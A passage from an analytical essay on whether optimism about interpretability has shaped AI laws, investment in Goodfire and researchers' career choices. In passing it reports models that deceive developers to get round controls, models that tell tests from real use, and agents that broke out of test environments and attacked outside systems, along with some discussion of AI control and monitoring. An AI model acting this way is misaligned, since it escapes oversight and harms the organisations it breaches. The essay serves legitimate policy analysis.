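California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to summarise the results of those assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but the law lets developers decide how to detect these cases. It does not require anyone to inspect a model's activations, and it does not specify how much weight such evidence should carry.

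New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, are broadly similar. New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to specifying tests. Companies sign it voluntarily, but they can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. For models that could pose systemic risks, it calls for state-of-the-art evaluations. Companies can choose the methods, and the code's examples include benchmarks, simulated attacks and model organisms. Under the code, outside evaluators should also be able to read a model's chain of thought, which is useful but still a form of output.

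A company could submit probe results or NLA descriptions as part of such an evaluation. The code sets no accuracy standard for them, so regulators would have to judge whether a clean result is reliable. They will probably face this question eventually. The International AI Safety Report, which advises governments, warned in February 2026 that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use. This makes behavioural results less reassuring and internal evidence more attractive, even though the internal evidence is no more accurate than before.

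The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess whether the controls work, which is different from searching a model for hidden objectives. A committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. In Mascellino's account, none of the layers specifies interpretability. A company could monitor its models with probes, by reading chains of thought, or both.

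President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves". The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

None of the requirements described here makes internal inspection compulsory. That fits Amodei's advice, but it is weak evidence that he influenced them. He acknowledges that the California task force had already mentioned some of the same ideas about disclosure. SB 53 also omits the part of his proposal that was specific to interpretability, a duty for companies to explain how they use it before release. His company may well have helped the cause of disclosure in general, since it publicly supported the bill, but that would be the effect of lobbying,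 not of claims about features or circuits.

We know of no public statement that lawmakers dropped a stricter version of the three state laws, the EU code or the Accord because they thought interpretability would soon solve the problem, or that they considered compulsory inspection and rejected it as premature. We would need evidence of the first to show that optimism about interpretability had weakened these rules, and of the second to show that doubts about interpretability had shaped them. Lawmakers may have left inspection out because it was immature, because companies opposed it, or because they never thought of it.

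Incidents are more likely than interpretability to have influenced the Accord. It asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Mascellino points out that this request followed disclosures by three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, about models that had gone beyond their test environments. This evidence is limited to timing and subject, but it is far more specific than anything connecting the Accord to interpretability.

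The public cannot check whether a federal framework for reviewing the most advanced AI models asks companies for white-box evidence or relies entirely on tests of behaviour. Trump ordered officials to develop the voluntary framework in June 2026. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that companies had agreed to it but that the administration did not plan to publish it. The order also allows officials to classify the process for deciding which models are covered. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release the framework.

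The Accord may become more specific, since Mascellino reports that the six companies also promised to meet regularly and develop shared safety standards. If those standards mention interpretability, it will matter whether companies must report how often their tools miss known flaws, and whether outside auditors can run the tools themselves instead of only reading the company's account of them.

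## Tracing the effect on funding and careers

The effect of optimistic accounts should be easier to trace in funding and careers than in legislation, because people who invest in interpretability or choose to work on it often say why in public. Some individual decisions are well documented. For example, Anthropic gave a safety reason for investing in an interpretability company, and Nanda has described how early results drew him into the field. It is much harder to show that publicity changed the field's total funding or number of researchers, or that other safety research suffered as a result.

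### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence that a claim influenced a funding or career decision is a reason given by the person who made it, although an investor's announcement also serves to promote the company. A claim published after the decision can't have caused it. An increase in funding or researchers after an essay or a discovery is weaker evidence, because all of AI has attracted more money and people in recent years. Interpretability would probably have grown even if nobody had compared it to an MRI scan.

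Comparing interpretability with other safety fields can help account for some of that general growth. Suppose applications to train with interpretability researchers rose by 60 per cent in the year after Amodei's essay, while applications to train in other safety research rose by 50 per cent. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the essay could explain only about 10 of the 60 percentage points. That estimate would be too low if the essay also drew people into other safety fields, and too high if the extra 10 points came from something else, such as a popular new tutorial.

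Estimates of the field's size are rough. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in 2025, said that mechanistic interpretability had grown in five years from "probably a handful of people" to "potentially hundreds". The field has grown, but some of the increase may come from counting people whose work hardly changed but took on a new name. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in language processing and computer vision used to study the insides of neural networks separately, sometimes with similar techniques, and only later came together under the term "mechanistic interpretability".

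### Goodfire's investors

Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, is an example of how varied the reasons for funding interpretability can be. SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) reports that the company raised $50 million in its second funding round in April 2025, about six months after raising an initial $7 million. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led the round, and Anthropic took part. Some of the earlier money had come from a fund that Anthropic and Menlo lead jointly, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*. In February 2026 another firm, B Capital, led a $150 million round that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

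The three rounds total $207 million. This figure doesn't measure spending on safety, and it leaves out other sources of funding. AI companies pay for their own interpretability teams, and governments and philanthropies such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences also fund AI research. A grant would usually be better evidence of a safety motive than an investment, because a grantmaker doesn't expect a profit.

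Goodfire's announcements describe several aims. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* assigns the 2025 money to research and to Ember, a product that lets customers inspect and change a model's internal features. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the 2026 round, lists model design, scientific discovery, basic research and alignment, but doesn't divide the money among them. A post by the investor Work-Bench, *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*, adds partnerships in the life sciences and with companies that build AI agents. The table compares the reasons that some of Goodfire's backers and partners gave.

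| Organisation | Role | Reason given | Main type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investor | Understanding and steering models is a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly | Safety |
| Menlo Ventures | Investor | Businesses need to understand and control AI, and people won't want black boxes to govern their lives | Commercial, with some concern about safety |
| Work-Bench | Investor | The firm had known Goodfire's chief executive for over eight years and had backed his previous company | Confidence in the founder |
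| Arc Institute | Research partner | Goodfire's tools had extracted new biological concepts from its DNA model | Scientific |

By Anthropic's account, optimism about interpretability influenced one of its funding decisions. In the 2025 announcement of the investment, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. But that optimism was his own, and his essay can't have caused the investment, because it came out later the same month and mentions that Anthropic was already investing in interpretability startups. The same belief probably motivated both the investment and the essay.

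Amodei also had a commercial reason. He writes in the essay that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries where customers value an explanation for a decision. His example is mortgage lending, where a legal requirement to explain decisions keeps out opaque models. A tool that solved this problem could make a great deal of money even if it never detected a deceptive model. He urges competitors who don't want Anthropic to have this advantage to spend more on interpretability.

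By 2026 Goodfire had reported that training guided by interpretability halved one language model's hallucinations, and that studying a biological model revealed a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Fewer hallucinations would make a model more reliable, and the Alzheimer's finding could be valuable to medicine, but neither result involved a hidden flaw or a deceptive model. An investment in Goodfire could therefore pay off even if interpretability never provides assurance that a model is safe.

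Earlier publicity may still have helped the company. Goodfire started less than a year before the April 2025 round, so it launched around the time of Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet or soon after. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, another venture capital firm, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, called Anthropic's work on SAEs "a really big moment for interpretability". He said the main reason for founding the company was that neural networks were taking on critical work and people would have to understand them to build them safely and reliably. The SAE results may have persuaded him that such understanding was possible, but they were real scientific advances, so they could have influenced him without exaggerated coverage.

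Ho has forecast faster progress than Amodei. According to the podcast's host, Ho predicted that we will "fully decode neural nets by 2028", at least two years before the earliest date in Amodei's bet. Ho admitted to being "very biased" about how well people could come to understand these models. A forecast like this might attract investors, but to show that it did, we would need to know that they believed it, and the reasons in the table don't depend on a date.

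Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he was "baffled" that interpretability startups without a product could raise $50 million, although he praised Goodfire's staff. His remark suggests that investors were paying for what they expected the research to become, as is normal with a young company. It doesn't show whether those expectations came from a paper, a newspaper or a conversation with the founders. Hype could plausibly have affected Goodfire's funding, but nobody has documented that it did.

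### OpenAI's interest after the break-ins

The largest sum publicly linked to interpretability is the $5 billion or more that OpenAI considered paying for Goodfire. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had looked into buying the startup for at least four times its February valuation. OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

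This timing suggests that failures as well as successes can attract money to interpretability. But outside investigators had relied mostly on reading what OpenAI's agents wrote to work out why they attacked Hugging Face, so the talks are better evidence of what OpenAI hoped to gain from interpretability research than of what the research had already achieved.

Optimistic research also seems to have contributed to OpenAI's interest in Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who argues that most individual neurons are understandable. The breaches may explain why OpenAI wanted help, and Cammarata's research may explain why it thought Goodfire could provide it. However, OpenAI has only explored an acquisition, so this does not count as actual spending.

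On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work on site to evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI calls these evaluations independent, but it had considered buying Goodfire, whose investors include Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI. Goodfire's case will be a good test of the programme's rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

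### Why people choose interpretability

Optimism about the science helped bring Nanda into the field. He told 80,000 Hours that he had always heard neural networks were inscrutable, which he found depressing. Then he came across work by Chris Olah, later his manager at Anthropic, showing that some neurons in image models detected curves and others responded to pictures of Donald Trump. He began to think researchers might one day understand everything important in a model. He expected the effort would probably fail, but thought the chance of success was high enough to justify trying.

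He was responding to a scientific discovery, a neuron that detects curves, which had not made any AI system safer. He has stayed in the field but given up the hope of near-complete understanding that first attracted him. We can't tell from one person's account how common this is. A survey of new researchers about which papers, essays or people influenced them would be better evidence, particularly if it included people who chose other kinds of safety work.

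Nanda thinks the field attracts people mainly because it is "an enormous nerd snipe", a problem so interesting that technical people find it hard to leave alone. It studies strange artificial brains that are changing the world, and nobody knows how they work. The results also look good in public. Nanda regards promoting research as a hobby and thinks several of his colleagues are good at it, while most AI safety researchers are not. His example is AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Researchers could present control as a contest of wits with a cleverer opponent, but they seldom do.

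Limitations also get lost in publicity. Nanda assumes that 95 per cent of people who see a Twitter thread never read past the first post, so he considers it dishonest to put an exciting claim there and leave the caveats for later. Golden Gate Claude excited people, but few asked him whether a written instruction could have produced the same behaviour. He thinks it probably couldn't have reproduced it exactly. A newcomer who sees mostly successes may conclude that the field is further along than it is.

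Practical advantages could explain much of the field's popularity even without hype. A beginner can run experiments on a small open model in a free online notebook, and the ARENA tutorials teach the main techniques through coding exercises. Newcomers don't need much theory, and experiments can produce answers quickly. Nanda says he gets very motivated by short feedback loops and would be much less effective in another field. One longtime critic also blames the field's admiration for its leading figures, though the effect of their prestige would be hard to separate from interest in their discoveries.

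In his 2025 essay, Amodei appealed directly to newcomers, calling it "an ideal time to join the field" because the new work on circuits had opened up many lines of research at once. He told academics that interpretability has the "flavor of basic science" and often needs little computing power, and he told neuroscientists that data is much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. He also mentioned vacancies on Anthropic's interpretability team.

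Some readers may have taken his advice. But Ho says many people in the field already come from computational neuroscience or cognitive science, so a neuroscientist who joined after April 2025 might have done so anyway. To attribute a career change to the essay, we would need new researchers who name it as a reason, or a rise in applications that did not also occur in other safety fields.

Not everyone who wants to join can, either. Nanda points out that teams can only grow so fast and that experienced researchers have limited time to train others. By the time of the interview, he had supervised about 50 people, many of them through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. Participants work full time in Berkeley for a couple of months and meet their mentor weekly. They have ranged from undergraduates to professors and financial analysts, and Nanda says this much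 supervision is often enough for a newcomer to produce a paper for a leading conference within three or four months.

Programmes like MATS could therefore increase the field's output considerably, but the figure of 50 describes one very active mentor. More useful data would show how applications, places and later jobs are split among interpretability and other kinds of safety research, and how that split has changed. If interpretability's share stayed the same while the programme grew, publicity about interpretability would be a poor explanation for the growth.

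### What newcomers hear now

Nanda's loss of faith in ambitious projects hasn't made him much more pessimistic about entering the field. But he told 80,000 Hours that interpretability attracts too many applicants compared with other safety work, and he advises anyone without a strong preference to choose a more neglected area. He would especially like more people to work on making AI safe in the first place, for instance by finding ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

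He also warns against treating people as interchangeable. Someone with an unusual talent for interpretability might contribute less in a neglected field, and people are bad at predicting where they will do well, so he suggests trying several fields and applying widely. This is sensible advice, and it limits what we can conclude from a subject's popularity. He has also encouraged people to leave interpretability. Cody Rushing, whom he supervised at MATS, now works on AI control at Redwood Research.

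Nanda advises people who do choose interpretability to start work quickly. Academics often make the mistake of reading 20 papers before attempting anything. He recommends that newcomers pick one paper, reproduce its result and extend it, treating their first few projects as practice and expecting to abandon some after two weeks. They need to be fluent in linear algebra and know the basics of probability, information theory and multivariable calculus, but they don't need a mathematics degree.

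Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, in its call for more practical projects, suggests that newcomers can achieve more by studying recent behaviour in capable models than by joining the many people already working on SAEs. Early-career researchers should usually start with a measurable task, even one they expect to change, because open-ended exploration takes more judgement. Many of the simple methods the team favours also need less computing power, which suits people outside the large companies.

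This advice partly conflicts with what makes the field easy to enter, which is that beginners can experiment cheaply on very small models. These models can be as unrepresentative as model organisms, so the DeepMind team expects researchers who use one to make an especially good case that their project is relevant to safety. A beginner can learn the techniques on a very small model but may have to move to a larger one to learn much about the systems people use.

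### Whether other safety work loses out

Barez and colleagues set out the argument that interpretability research takes skilled people and a lot of computing power that could go to other safety work. Training a set of the tools behind attribution graphs for a fairly small model, with 9 billion parameters, can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and the largest models are far bigger. If better safety training or tests of behaviour could reduce risk sooner with the same resources, devoting too much to interpretability would leave AI less safe overall.

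They also warn against waiting for complete understanding before using a model, which would postpone benefits and deprive researchers of evidence about how the model behaves in real use. But these harms are mostly hypothetical for now, because AI companies are releasing models that nobody fully understands. Objections to the tools that need the most computing power also don't apply to probes, which need very little.

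Barez and colleagues classify opportunity cost as a long-term risk and false confidence as a current one. They give the example of heavy investment in interpretability delaying behavioural safeguards, but they don't identify a safeguard that this has delayed. If interpretability does draw effort away from other safety work, part of that happens now, when researchers choose which skills to learn and companies decide which teams to expand. The consequences might take years to appear.

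Nanda accepts part of this argument. He told 80,000 Hours that a bias towards one field leads to a bad allocation of resources, but he also said that many people who work on interpretability would not otherwise work on AI safety at all, and that he might be one of them. Both effects can occur at once, so the overall result depends on how large each one is.

A simple calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose N people join interpretability, and a share s of them would otherwise have done other safety work. Let a be the average safety benefit of a person in interpretability and b the average benefit of a person in the other work. The net gain is:

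N(a − sb)

Interpretability's growth is therefore good for safety if a is greater than s times b. Suppose 100 new researchers each contribute half a unit of benefit in interpretability and would contribute one unit in other safety work. If 40 of them would otherwise have done that work, safety gains 50 units and loses 40. If 70 would have, it gains 50 and loses 70. So interpretability's growth could do more good than harm even if the field is less useful than other safety work, provided it mostly attracts people who would otherwise have worked outside safety.

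Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence. The calculation also needs to include how much the people joining now contribute, which may be less than earlier researchers did if the field already has more applicants than mentors. Training places are limited in other fields too, so AI control loses nothing when someone chooses interpretability if they would not have found a place in AI control. Moves such as Rushing's reduce the loss further, because some of the skills people learn in interpretability are useful elsewhere.

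The same reasoning probably gives a different answer for money. A venture capital firm that passed on Goodfire would most likely have invested in another company rather than donated to a safety charity, so s is probably low for most of Goodfire's funding. It may be higher for Anthropic's contribution, which the company could have spent on its own safety teams. Some of the investment has also moved experienced researchers between employers instead of adding new ones. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, used to lead a research team at DeepMind, and Lee Sharkey, whose group helped to develop SAEs for language models, came from Apollo Research.

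Barez and colleagues recommend that investors compare how much a large investment in interpretability would likely improve safety with what the same resources could achieve elsewhere. This is the right comparison for someone whose aim is safety, but a firm that wants to sell reliable AI to banks or find markers for a disease has no reason to make it.

Interpretability research is most likely to seriously set back other safety work inside AI companies, where the two may compete for the same staff, computing power and time before a release. The time Anthropic's researchers spent on interpretability for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, for example, could have gone into designing more realistic security exercises. That doesn't make the work a mistake, since nobody knew then which tests would matter. The two also don't always compete. Studying a model's internals produced one of Anthropic's safeguards,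 a probe for dangerous requests.
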